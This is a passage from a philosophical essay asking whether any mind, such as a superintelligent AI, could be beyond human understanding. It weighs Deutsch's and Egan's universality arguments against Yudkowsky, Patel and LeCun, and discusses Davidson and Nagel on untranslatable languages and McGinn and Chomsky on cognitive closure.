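I think Burge has the stronger argument, but the dispute is about whether we *know* the theorem. Many mathematicians were unhappy for another reason. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, wrote that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", although he had helped find a simpler proof. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, saw "a hint of defeat" in Appel and Haken's success. Paul Erdős accepted the proof but said he would be happier with one that didn't use a computer, according to *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014). As *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) observes, mathematicians often look for a second proof of a theorem, which they would have no reason to do if they only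 wanted to be sure it was true.

Mathematicians understand the method fairly well, though, by the test of new cases. The older proofs guarantee at least one place where we can simplify a map. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) proves that the number of separate places grows in proportion to the size of the map. A program can work on many of them in each round, so it can colour large maps much faster than before. Mathematicians probably could not have extended the method this way without understanding it. But nobody can hold all the cases in mind at once and see why every one of them works.

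### Explanations longer than a life

Suppose the shortest explanation of some truth is a trillion lines long. Someone who read a line every second, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would get through about 1.7 billion lines, so she would need almost 600 lifetimes to finish, even if every line were easy. The gap between her and any mind that could take in the whole explanation would be a practical one. An explanation could also be short but require a person to keep thousands of things in mind at once. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) predicts that machines will soon write proofs that no one could fathom "in a single human life".

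The word "shortest" matters because a long explanation may have a short equivalent that nobody has found. There is no general method for proving that it doesn't.

Yampolskiy calls a decision *unexplainable* if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and *incomprehensible* if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. If the bank tells the applicant only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that affected the decision. If it gives all hundred, along with all the network's weights, the applicant learns nothing useful.

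He supports this with a point about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits, but only seven shorter strings (counting the empty one), so no code can shorten all eight. The same is true at every length, which means some decisions must have no accurate description shorter than the full one.

That is correct, but it doesn't show that any decision we care about is one of them. It is also strange to ask for complete accuracy in an explanation, since we understand an eclipse without knowing the position of every rock on the moon. Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation cannot be both accurate and understandable, but one of his examples seems to refute this. A chess program might explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. This is a complete explanation, and a good player can follow it.

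His unexplainability is mostly a form of opacity. He says the problem would remain if the listener were another AI, so it isn't specific to humans. Incomprehensibility is closer to a practical gap, since he writes that people will "fail in practice" to comprehend some explanations, even if they could in theory succeed with infinite time. Elsewhere he goes further and says that we are not smart enough for certain concepts, and he puts the barrier at an IQ of about 250 because nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another, and no population exists on which anyone could calibrate a test for a score of 250, which is ten standard deviations above the average. He also appeals to Gödel's proof that some truths of arithmetic are unprovable in a given formal system. That limit also applies to machines that reason by fixed rules, so it doesn't separate their understanding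 from ours.

### Concepts out of reach

A gap in principle is one that teaching cannot close. *Strong uncontainability*, another LessWrong article, describes showing the blueprint of an air conditioner to someone from the tenth century. However clever she was, she would not expect it to cool a house, because she would know nothing about electricity or how pressure affects temperature. She could learn about both, but a chimpanzee could not. If humans are to some possible mind as chimpanzees are to us, we have what philosophers call cognitive closure, meaning that our make-up prevents us from forming the concepts that some truth requires.

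No amount of failed teaching would prove this, because a student who is lost after ten years might have succeeded in the eleventh. A practical gap is much easier to establish, because the time allowed for learning is limited to a lifetime.

### Who has to understand, and with what help

Whether something is beyond human understanding also depends on three further questions, and the trillion-line explanation gives different answers to each.

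"Beyond human understanding" can mean beyond any one person or beyond humanity as a whole. If a billion people each read a thousand lines, at one line per second, they could check a trillion-line text in about seventeen minutes, but none of them would understand all of it. Humanity as a whole already knows far more than any one person does, as von Neumann noticed about mathematics, but it is not obvious that a crowd can understand something that none of its members understands.

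Whether something is beyond human understanding can depend on whether people are allowed tools. Yampolskiy compares the roughly seven items that people can hold in short-term memory with the trillion that a machine might hold. With pencil and paper, people can keep track of many more than seven. A proof-checking program would let one person know that every line of a trillion-line proof was correct. The check would not tell her why the theorem was true, but Duede and Davey argue that she would still have genuine mathematical knowledge, even if the machine that wrote the proof were completely opaque.

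*In practice or in principle?* With endless time and notebooks, the same person might get to the end and understand it all. But "in principle" can also count too much as understanding. If we knew the rules of a superior mind, we could in theory carry them out by hand, given enough paper. *Strong uncontainability* calls this a trivial sense of understanding, and I agree. The person doing it could produce the right answer without being able to say why it was right, like the machine that told odd rows of strokes from even ones.

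### Which sense the argument needs

Vinge wrote that at the singularity "the world will pass beyond our understanding". That would require more than unpredictable moves, which we can often understand later, or opaque minds, which we already live among.

A mind can be beyond human understanding in practice because people don't have enough time to follow its reasoning. Suppose a government adopts a machine's plan for the economy, and the shortest explanation of the plan would take 600 lifetimes, or about 48,000 years, to read. The citizens could understand it in principle, but not while the plan was changing their lives. Speed alone might put a mind beyond us in this way, since Vinge's sped-up human mind could finish in a day an argument that would take a person many lifetimes. Following an argument is often much quicker than discovering it, but it may still take too long.

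The impossibility claim is usually that no mind could understand something that humans could not, in principle, understand too. Deutsch and Egan defend it using the idea of a universal machine, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If human minds are universal in a similar way, people could eventually understand anything, though not necessarily within a lifetime.

This is a serious problem for the three-line argument against the singularity. The singularity doesn't require anything to be beyond human understanding in principle. It does require some things to be beyond human understanding in practice, but universality gives us no reason to think that's impossible.

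A defender could reply that only a gap in principle counts as a singularity. That saves the argument only by changing its subject, and the citizens with the 48,000-year plan would be no better off. A more interesting reply is that people will always be able to shorten the explanations, or improve their own tools and brains, before the gap becomes too wide. Perhaps they will, but this is a forecast about whether human understanding can keep pace with more advanced minds, and a proof that human minds are universal would not settle it.

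## The argument that human minds are already universal

The best reason anyone has given for thinking that people can understand anything starts from Turing's discovery that one machine can do the work of all the others. If a brain is such a machine, it seems that no other mind could have a thought that a brain could not have too. With every step written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Thinking is computation.
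2. A universal machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal machine.
4. So a human brain can carry out the computations of any other mind, given enough time and memory.
5. Anyone who carries out the computations behind a thought understands that thought.
6. So people can understand whatever any other mind understands, given enough time and memory.
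7. Technology can supply the time and the memory.
8. So no mind is beyond human understanding.

Defenders usually go straight from step 4 to step 6, but the conclusion doesn't follow without step 5, which is the weakest step.

### Deutsch, Egan and Aaronson

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, claimed that human beings can explain anything that can be explained. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) gave a short version of the reasoning in response to the worry that artificial general intelligences, or AGIs, might be to humans as humans are to insects. He argued that all thinking is computation and any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains can "think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

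Deutsch explained the argument in more detail in a 2022 interview with Patel, *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, where he split the question into hardware and software. Our hardware can run any program, he said, and if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He then responded to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens might have brains adapted to concepts that ours cannot form, however much memory we add. Deutsch imagined someone born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, he argued, so an artificial device that calculated the same signals and doses could replace it, and the person would then feel love. He thinks the same would be true of a part that produced mathematical insight.

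Egan was more tentative. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he compared his 1988 Amiga 500 with his 2008 iMac. If he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, the old computer could do anything the new one could, except respond to outside events in real time. Egan suspected that "something broadly similar" is true of minds. Aliens with a billion years of history might think faster than us and know far more, but he thought they would reason with the same basic tools. With enough patience and a very large notebook, we could then follow whatever they told us.

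In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) argued from a limit on what machines can compute. He pointed out that people who expect minds as far above ours as ours are above dogs' might equally expect machines as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata, and there are none. A finite automaton is a device with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Suppose one with 100 states has to check whether a row of strokes is followed by an equal number of crosses. There are 101 counts from 0 to 100 strokes, so at least two of them, say 3 and 57, must leave the device in the same state. It will then give the same answer for 3 strokes and 3 crosses as for 57 strokes and 3 crosses, and one of those answers will be wrong. A Turing machine avoids this problem because it can write notes on an endless tape. Giving it a second tape or more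 symbols may make it faster, but won't let it compute anything new.

Computing has a threshold above which computers differ only in speed and memory. The three writers draw different conclusions from this. Deutsch says flatly that people can explain everything that can be explained. Egan only suspects that minds have a similar threshold. Aaronson doesn't think the singularity is impossible. In 2008 he guessed that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away, but he thought it compatible with the laws of physics. The one idea he had "real trouble with" was that we would understand the new minds no better than dogs understand us.

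He also accepted that a singularity of speed was possible. Someone who thought 10,000 times as fast as we do would do almost fourteen months of our thinking in an hour. We could understand the history made by such people only "by playing it in extreme slow motion", as Aaronson put it. A year of that history could take us 10,000 years to follow, so this would still be a singularity in Vinge's sense.

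### If thinking is computation

Critics such as John Searle and Roger Penrose deny that thinking is computation, and many people who doubt the singularity agree with them. Those people can't use the argument from universality, so they need a separate argument if they want to claim that human minds are universal. If understanding needs something that no computer has, we can't infer from Turing's result which minds can understand what, and a brain sufficiently unlike ours might have more of it than we do.

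Someone who does accept that thinking is computation has conceded a lot to Good and Vinge, because a computer with the right program could then think. Deutsch is happy with this. He calls AGIs people, thinks they should have full human rights, and used the subtitle of his earlier essay *Creative blocks* to claim that the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence must be possible.

### Whether a brain is a universal machine

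Anyone who can follow simple rules with pencil and paper can do what a Turing machine does, and Turing modelled his machines on a human clerk. But without the paper, a brain has a fixed, though enormous, number of possible states, which makes it a finite automaton. Strictly speaking, a laptop is one too. A person therefore crosses Aaronson's threshold only with an endless supply of paper.

This may seem like quibbling, since notebooks are cheap. There is a more serious problem, which one of the readers who commented on Egan's interview noticed. Earthworms have neurons too, so if having the right kind of parts were enough, earthworms should be able to understand us. Deutsch said something to Patel that makes the problem worse. He guesses that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons, in effect copying the program of a human mind into its brain.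 The ape has less memory, but people don't use all of theirs at once either. (He adds that the experiment would be highly immoral.)

If he is right, an ape's brain is already good enough as hardware, yet no ape will ever learn quantum mechanics from a teacher, however much time and however many notes we allow it. The ape faces a gap in principle because it has the wrong program. We therefore can't conclude from the universality of our hardware that we face no such gap, because our program might also be the wrong one for some things.

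Egan's Amiga comparison has the same difficulty, since the Amiga can't do the iMac's work until someone loads a suitable program. Nobody can wipe a person's brain and load another mind's program into it. People acquire new ways of thinking mainly by learning them, and the dispute is about whether we could learn an alien's way of thinking.

### Calculating without understanding

The remaining way to run another mind's program is to carry it out by hand, and we can estimate how long that would take for a language model. The model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Suppose it uses 49 billion of its parameters, the numbers fixed during training, to produce each token. Each parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 98 billion operations. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each operation and worked without a break would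 need about 31,000 years to produce one token, and over nine million years to produce an answer of 300 tokens.

Suppose the answer is the proof of a new theorem, in a language she can't read. After nine million years she has the proof on paper but has learned no mathematics from it. If she could do a trillion operations a second, she would have the first token in a tenth of a second and understand it no better. She is like the man in Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Deutsch thinks present AI systems don't understand anything, but the example works equally well with a program that does, such as an exact emulation of one of Egan's aliens.

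A defender might say that the whole arrangement of clerk, rules and paper understands the theorem, even if the clerk doesn't. That could be true, but step 5 is still false of the clerk, because she doesn't understand the theorem, even though she does all the thinking for a mind that does.

She could do better by studying her notes. Over the years she might notice that certain groups of numbers always grow large when the proof mentions a curve, form a theory about why, and test it on the next page. She might eventually understand the whole proof this way. But to do so she would have to come up with explanations, and her ability to follow rules doesn't guarantee that she will succeed at that.

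### From computing to explaining

So the case depends on a second kind of universality. A being is computationally universal if it can carry out any computation, and it is what Deutsch calls a universal explainer if it can understand anything that can be understood. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a blog post by an admirer, derives the second from the first, using the thesis that a universal computer can compute anything that any other system can. But if computational universality were enough, every laptop would be a universal explainer. Deutsch himself treats the two as different. In *Creative blocks* he wrote that the ability that distinguishes human brains differs in kind from every other function of a program, and that nobody can specify it the way programmers specify the others.

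A puzzle about Turing machines shows how different running a machine can be from understanding what it will do. Take all the machines with five states and two symbols, start each on a blank tape, and ask which one runs longest before stopping. The record holder stops after 47,176,870 steps, which a laptop can run in about a second. But proving that this is the record requires showing that every machine still running after that many steps will never stop. No amount of watching can establish that, so someone has to find a reason why those machines run forever. When Yudkowsky used the puzzle in a 2008 essay, the figure was only a conjecture, and mathematicians did not prove it until 2024.

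Conversely, people can understand things they can't compute. In a hypothetical example Deutsch gave Patel, the laws of physics contain a function f that no computer can evaluate. We couldn't make some predictions, but we could still write "f(x)", work out the properties of f, and understand its role in the world.

One of Deutsch's reasons for claiming that humans are universal explainers comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all knowledge grows by guessing and then criticising the guesses. If there is no other way to create knowledge, then aliens and AGIs cannot have a method that humans lack.

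But two minds can share a method and still differ in what they can guess. A person who can't form the idea of a prime number will never have a conjecture about primes to criticise. Deutsch himself says that the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI, and that it should be impossible to know in advance which ideas it will never have. Humans may well meet the second condition, but that would show only that nobody can say which ideas are closed to us, not that every idea is open to us.

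His other reason is that universality tends to arrive all at once. *The Beginning of Infinity* has a chapter of examples, including number systems. Writing ever larger numbers in Roman numerals requires new symbols or clumsy repetition, but ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place are enough to write any whole number. A small change to the system removed the limit on its range. Deutsch believes that human thought went through a similar change.

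Our own history provides some evidence that human minds are universal. Deutsch argues that even before modern humans evolved, our ancestors had to understand what other people were trying to do to copy complicated skills such as making fires. For hundreds of thousands of years they used this ability for almost nothing else. In his view, innovation brought them so little benefit that it can hardly have affected how their brains evolved. Yet brains that evolved for learning to make clothes and campfires later produced quantum theory. An ability that is useful so far beyond its original purpose could easily be general.

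Human understanding could also reach very far and still have a limit. There is a simple proof that ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but no one has proved that human guesses, or the languages and notations people invent to express them, are enough for every explanation. This part of the argument is an extrapolation from our successes, which would look the same to us whether or not there were explanations we had failed to think of.

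### The charge of believing in the supernatural

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also argues that if only superhuman minds could understand some things, the world would be inexplicable as far as we are concerned, and we might as well believe in gods. The ancient Greeks explained winter by saying that the goddess Persephone had to spend part of each year in the underworld. If we allow for a realm that only superhumans can understand, we have no good reason to reject this story, because its defenders can answer any question about how it works by saying that the answer is beyond us.

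This is a good objection to using what we can't understand as an explanation. A scientist who says that an engine failed for reasons beyond human understanding has explained nothing, and could have said the same about any engine. But someone who says that some things may be beyond our grasp isn't trying to explain winter or anything else. Such things also wouldn't have to be supernatural. A dog can't understand why there is no largest prime number, but that doesn't make prime numbers supernatural. Something could obey exact laws that an alien understands and a human doesn't.

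Patel asked Deutsch whether he had a strong reason to think that every interesting problem can be solved. Deutsch admitted that he couldn't prove it and that no experiment could refute it, but he argued that every particular claim to the contrary is a bad explanation. Someone could also claim that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago and will behave exactly like him for the next few minutes, and nothing observed in that time would refute that either. According to Deutsch, anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why, as mathematicians do when they prove that a proposition is undecidable.

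That standard is sensible, and it also applies to the claim that no mind could be beyond human understanding. Deutsch explains this by arguing that people are universal explainers, but the evidence for that is suggestive at best.

### Yudkowsky and the chimpanzee

Egan's best-known critic on this point is Yudkowsky. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that Egan seems to believe humans can understand anything understandable, but he disagrees. He thinks some insights are available only to a brain that is large enough and well enough designed, that human brains are not the largest or best designed in this sense, and that there is probably no maximum.

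Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. As a child he worked on one for months, then learned from a library book that it couldn't be solved because somebody had taken it apart and reassembled it wrongly. The obstacle is a property called parity. Any turn of the cube amounts to an even number of swaps between pieces, so if someone has pulled out two pieces and exchanged them, which is a single swap, no series of turns will undo it. A child can grasp this and use the idea in other parts of mathematics. Yudkowsky would bet that nobody could teach it to a chimpanzee, although someone might train the animal to turn the faces.

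The chimpanzee example shows that there can be gaps in principle between minds made of the same kind of material, but it gives no direct evidence of another gap above us. Deutsch would say that the chimpanzee can't explain anything, while the child has full explanatory power, and that a jump from none to all can happen only once. Yudkowsky believes there is no maximum but doesn't argue for this, calling it a deep topic and leaving it aside. His essay gives us a reason to doubt Deutsch's threshold, but someone who already believes in the threshold can reject that reason without contradiction.

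The dispute would be easier to settle if we knew whether the power to explain comes in degrees. Patel gave the example of a cat that opens a door by jumping onto the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it. If creativity can be limited, Patel said, ours might be limited too. Deutsch replied that a wolf chasing a rabbit also does things no wolf has done before, because it has never met that arrangement of trees. He said the wolf is following a very sophisticated program supplied by its genes, and another wolf in the same position would do the same. Humans, he said, can do things that take much less programming but that no animal can do, such as sitting round a fire and telling a story about the wolf.

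Deutsch may be right about the cat. But his position requires that there be no intermediate cases, either among living animals or among the ancestors between ape-like creatures and us, and he has given no way to check this.

### Patel's objection from differences between people

If every human being is a universal explainer, nearly anyone could understand anything. Patel's essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* argues against this. The podcast *Universality and IQ* describes the essay as really a defence of IQ theory against fans of Deutsch who think that universality refutes it. Among others, the podcast compares Patel with Brett Hall, who argues that if we are all universal explainers, we are all equally intelligent, meaning that we have an equal capacity to learn.

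In the interview, Patel put the objection to Deutsch. Between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which means they had trouble with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that some people have such severe brain damage that they would need new hardware, but with nearly a quarter of the population the trouble must be in the software. He compared them with Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to flee to a country whose language they had never wanted to learn, and they learned it quickly. People who can't read a driving licence would have to learn much more than a language, including ways of thinking that other people picked up in childhood, but he believes that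 they could.

Patel said that if people's difficulties were only a matter of choice, it was mysterious that they would also choose lower marks and worse-paid jobs. He added that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted by different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days, and that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch said that correlations are everywhere and that the twin studies control for only a few things. For example, parents in both families might unknowingly respond to some feature of the twins' shared appearance in ways that raise or lower both children's scores.

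Patel has the stronger argument here. Deutsch's own test of a good explanation is that its details are hard to change without ruining it, and an explanation that relies on an unknown feature affecting parents in some unknown way, without their knowing, is very easy to change. But even if Patel is entirely right about genes and IQ, his evidence shows that people differ a lot in how quickly and easily they learn. That counts against Hall's claim that we all have an equal capacity, but it does not show that anyone would fail to understand quantum computing after a thousand years of patient teaching.

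Another reader of Egan's interview was willing to suppose that he, Einstein and an alien are all Turing machines, but he doubted that it mattered much in practice, given that his own time is limited. He pointed out that two chess programs on the same hardware can be 400 Elo points apart, which makes the better one a ten-to-one favourite.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

Two of the best-known people in AI publicly debated a version of this argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He called people's sense that their own intelligence is general "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which he said we are bad at because we can't search through enough moves or keep enough of them in memory.

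Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that in theory a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called both human brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines". He was more struck that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess than that they play it badly.

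LeCun gave his reasons more fully the next year. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) reports him as saying that no system can be completely general, because the "no free lunch" theorems imply that a learner can learn only a small share of all possible tasks efficiently. Suppose a learner has studied some examples and must now answer yes or no about three new ones. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing gets one and a half answers right on average. A learner can do better only if some sets are more likely than others and its guesses tend to match the likelier ones.

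Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than they seem to. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun about what it can learn efficiently. Both can be right, and if they are, a mind with different leanings from ours might quickly learn things that would take us a very long time. For instance, LeCun hopes AI models will predict the behaviour of parts of living cells, which he thinks are too complex for a single human being to understand. He also has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field.

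Hassabis's position is close to premise 3, though he adds the word "approximate", and it applies to machines as much as to people. He doesn't claim that anyone who can compute something understands it.

### How much time and memory

Even if every premise is granted, the conclusion depends heavily on the condition "given enough time and memory". Deutsch mentioned to Patel the case of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ routes. A computer that checked a billion routes every second would need about 140 trillion years to check them all, which is about ten thousand times the age of the universe.

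People do solve this problem for 30 cities, and for tens of thousands, because mathematicians found methods that avoid checking most of the routes. A good idea can therefore reduce a calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe to one that takes seconds. Two minds could both be universal machines, but if only one had the idea, it would solve the problem within hours and the other never would. How fast a mind solves a problem depends on far more than how fast its parts run, and better hardware may not make up for a missing idea.

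Even if thinking is computation and people are universal explainers, the argument proves only that people could in principle understand anything another mind could. Showing that they could do so in practice also requires the claim that technology can supply the necessary time and memory.

### Augmentation as a reply

Deutsch points out that people have used technology to help them think ever since they invented writing and tallying. He expects this to continue, so that whatever speeds up the machines will speed us up too. He was still discussing whether augmented humans will keep up with AI in the interview *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (2026), whose host describes him as believing that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans do.

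As a forecast, this may be too hopeful. Building a faster chip doesn't give engineers a way to connect it to a brain, and if connecting it takes longer than building it, the delay could matter enormously. If a machine thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person and engineers need two years to give people the same speed, the machine will have had the equivalent of 20,000 years to think by the time they finish. Patel told Deutsch that he didn't accept that human speed and memory could be expanded so easily, but they moved on without discussing it.

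Even if augmentation works, *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, objects that a radically augmented person would have a different kind of intelligence, so Deutsch is changing what "human" means without saying so. But this doesn't follow. A five-year-old can't follow a calculus proof, but twenty years later, with a bigger and much altered brain, she may teach calculus, and everyone would agree that she is the one who learned it. Likewise, if a person's mind grew gradually through augmentation and she remembered her old life, it would be natural to say that *she* had come to understand what the machines understood.

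She still couldn't have understood it before the additions, and people without them still can't. How serious a concession this is depends on what the additions do. If they only give her more speed and memory, the gap between her and unaugmented people is practical. If they give her a new ability, as in Deutsch's own example of a device that replaces a missing part of the brain, then no amount of time, notes and teaching would have been enough without the device, and the gap is one of principle. Augmentation would then contradict the argument it was meant to support.

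The remaining claim is that, for any mind, human beings could eventually change themselves enough to understand it. This may well be true, but it doesn't count against the singularity, because Vinge included augmented people among the minds that could bring it about. If augmentation succeeds as Deutsch hopes, some of the minds that ordinary people can't follow will be augmented people.

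## Unrecognisable minds and unthinkable concepts

Deutsch argued from the nature of brains and explanations that human beings can understand everything. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued from how people interpret one another's speech that we can make no sense of a language we could never translate. If he is right, it is hard to see how a mind could be beyond human understanding. By contrast, Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn think that human minds, like dogs' minds, have built-in limits, and that some truths are permanently out of our reach.

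### Davidson on untranslatable languages

A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts that people use to sort their experience. Some philosophers and linguists have held that two cultures, or scientists before and after a revolution, can have schemes so different that neither side can express what the other believes. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, replied that nobody has made sense of this idea. He treated a scheme as a language, or a set of languages that people can translate into each other. A completely alien scheme would then be a language we couldn't translate any significant part of. He also noticed that people who believed in alien schemes kept explaining them in familiar words. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that English and Hopi, a Native American language, cannot "be calibrated", and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences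 mean.

With its steps numbered, the argument against untranslatable languages is roughly this:

1. Anyone who speaks a language has a great many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions.
2. We can't tell what those beliefs and intentions are unless we can translate the speaker's words.
3. So we can't have evidence that something is speaking without also having evidence that we could translate it.
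4. No other test of what counts as a language works independently of translation.
5. So we can't make sense of a language that we could never translate.

Davidson didn't think the first three steps were enough. Without more support, he said, step 3 is little more than a decision to call only translatable things languages. Most of his paper is therefore about step 4.

People who believe in alien schemes usually say that a language organises the world or fits the evidence, and that something could do either without our being able to translate it. Davidson answers the first idea by comparing the world to a closet. You can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but you wouldn't know what to do if someone told you to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. Likewise, a language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it. To recognise that it does so, we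 would have to pick out the same things ourselves, and then we could already translate some of the language.

As for fitting the evidence, a theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would then have to be "largely true but not translatable", and Davidson doubts that we understand truth apart from translation. He relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a satisfactory theory of truth for German, say, must imply statements like this one:

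"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half of the statement is a translation of the German sentence. If nobody could translate a language into English, we couldn't write any statement of this kind for it.

Davidson considers an objection to his argument. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but the differences add up, so nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we would wonder whether we had understood *him*. This reply seems weak. If we had talked to Saturnians for years about meals and the weather, we would have as much reason to trust our translation of their word for "translate" as of any other. We could also test this by asking the Saturnian to have a Plutonian fetch a red stone from the next valley. If the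 stone arrived, Davidson could rightly point out that we had just translated a Plutonian sentence, but we might never translate many more.

### From languages to minds

Anyone who wants to use Davidson's argument to support the impossibility claim has to add two more premises:

6. A mind beyond human understanding would have a language that we could never translate.
7. If we can't make sense of something, it can't exist.

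Davidson argues for neither claim. He concludes only that we could never have grounds for judging that someone else's concepts or beliefs were completely unlike ours. He adds that it would be just as wrong to announce that all speakers share a common scheme, because if we can't intelligibly say that schemes are different, we can't intelligibly say that they are one. The claim that every possible mind has concepts we could grasp is very close to that announcement.

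Without premise 7, the argument shows at most that we would fail to recognise certain minds. It doesn't rule out one of them running the economy. Suppose a network of machines reorganised world trade every night, and nobody could interpret the signals that passed between them. On Davidson's principle, we would have no grounds for calling the signals a language. But even if we called the network just a strange machine, people would still be living among events they couldn't understand.

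Premise 6 has a different problem. Davidson distinguishes complete failure of translation, in which we can translate no significant range of sentences, from partial failure. He accepts that a language may contain words with no equivalent in another. We can be clear about such breakdowns, he says, when they are "local enough", because the rest of our translation helps us see what is missing.

Davidson thinks we can begin to interpret speakers only by assuming that they are right about most things, as we see them, and choosing meanings for their words that make them right. Davidson calls this charity, and thinks we have no choice about it. Suppose a ketch sails past, and a friend with good eyesight says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. You will probably conclude that your friend uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch,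 since otherwise you would have to suppose that he can't see where a mast is.

Suppose a machine has talked to us for years about boats, meals and medicine, and we find it right about nearly everything. It also has a word, "drell", which it uses whenever it designs a drug. The drugs work, but nobody can learn to apply the word, however patiently the machine explains it. We wouldn't doubt that the machine was speaking, because we could understand the rest of what it said. Davidson would add that we have no principle for deciding whether the machine has a concept we lack or merely some beliefs we don't share. Either way, we couldn't follow how it designs drugs. Davidson needs only partial translation to recognise a mind, and the singularity requires no more than a mind that we can only partly translate.

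Such a machine could also translate everything we said, while we could translate only part of what it said. Davidson sets cases like this aside in half a sentence, saying he will "neglect possible asymmetries", but they are ordinary. A small child who overhears her parents discussing a mortgage knows that they are speaking, and may know that it is about money, but she couldn't put what they say into her own words. Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, objects on similar grounds that Davidson's principle conflicts with any account of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. He doesn't want to bring back conceptual relativism, but he thinks the principle is inconsistent with the rest of Davidson's programme.

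### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They have a language, which we can translate into part of ours, and they know a good deal about the world, but none of them will ever understand general relativity. Relativity would still be true if they were the only people who had ever existed, though nobody would be able to grasp it. Nagel then imagined beings who are to us as we are to these people. They could point to truths that we can't conceive of, and those truths would still exist, beyond our understanding, even if the beings had never existed.

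Nagel took Davidson to hold that reality extends only as far as we could conceive. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states this view as a "conceivability thesis": necessarily, if something exists, then there could be someone who counts as one of us and who conceives that it exists. Edward points out that Nagel never defines "we", although he clearly excludes the nine-year-olds. One of us seems to be anybody whose mental powers are not much greater or smaller than Nagel's. By that standard, a heavily augmented person would not be one of us, so Deutsch's plan to keep up with the machines by improving our brains would not rescue the thesis.

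Nagel is an extreme realist about such matters. Alan Thomas, in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, describes him as refusing to limit reality to what we can know.

A bright nine-year-old in Nagel's imaginary world could repeat Davidson's argument that nobody could ever judge that other minds had radically different concepts. But he would be wrong to conclude from it that no mind could understand more than he and his friends could. Since the same reasoning would lead him to a false conclusion, we can't rely on it either.

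This doesn't show that we are in his position. Someone who believes in a threshold of understanding can say that the nine-year-olds are below it, that we are above it, and that Nagel's higher beings are only imaginary. Davidson could also object that the example doesn't affect his argument, since we can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, and they can translate quite a lot of what we say. Nagel's example doesn't refute Davidson's narrower conclusion that we couldn't recognise a mind with which we had no beliefs in common, but that conclusion doesn't support the impossibility claim.

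### Cognitive closure

McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure" for a mind's inability to form the concepts needed to understand some property of the world. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give three conditions for it. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind itself. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any other creature in our place would share it. Our inability to predict a truly random event doesn't count either, because even a perfect mind couldn't predict one. Second, the obstacle must be permanent in principle. Third, it must be complete, so that the mind can never produce a true theory of the property.

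Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people haven't solved but could, from mysteries, which they can't solve even in principle. His reason for expecting mysteries comes from his work on language. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioğlu, 2016) quotes him arguing that the properties of the mind that let people acquire human languages also make other possible languages unlearnable for them. A child can work out a grammar from scattered remarks because she is built to consider some grammars and ignore the rest. If our ability to form scientific theories works the same way, whatever makes some theories easy for us to find also puts others out of reach.

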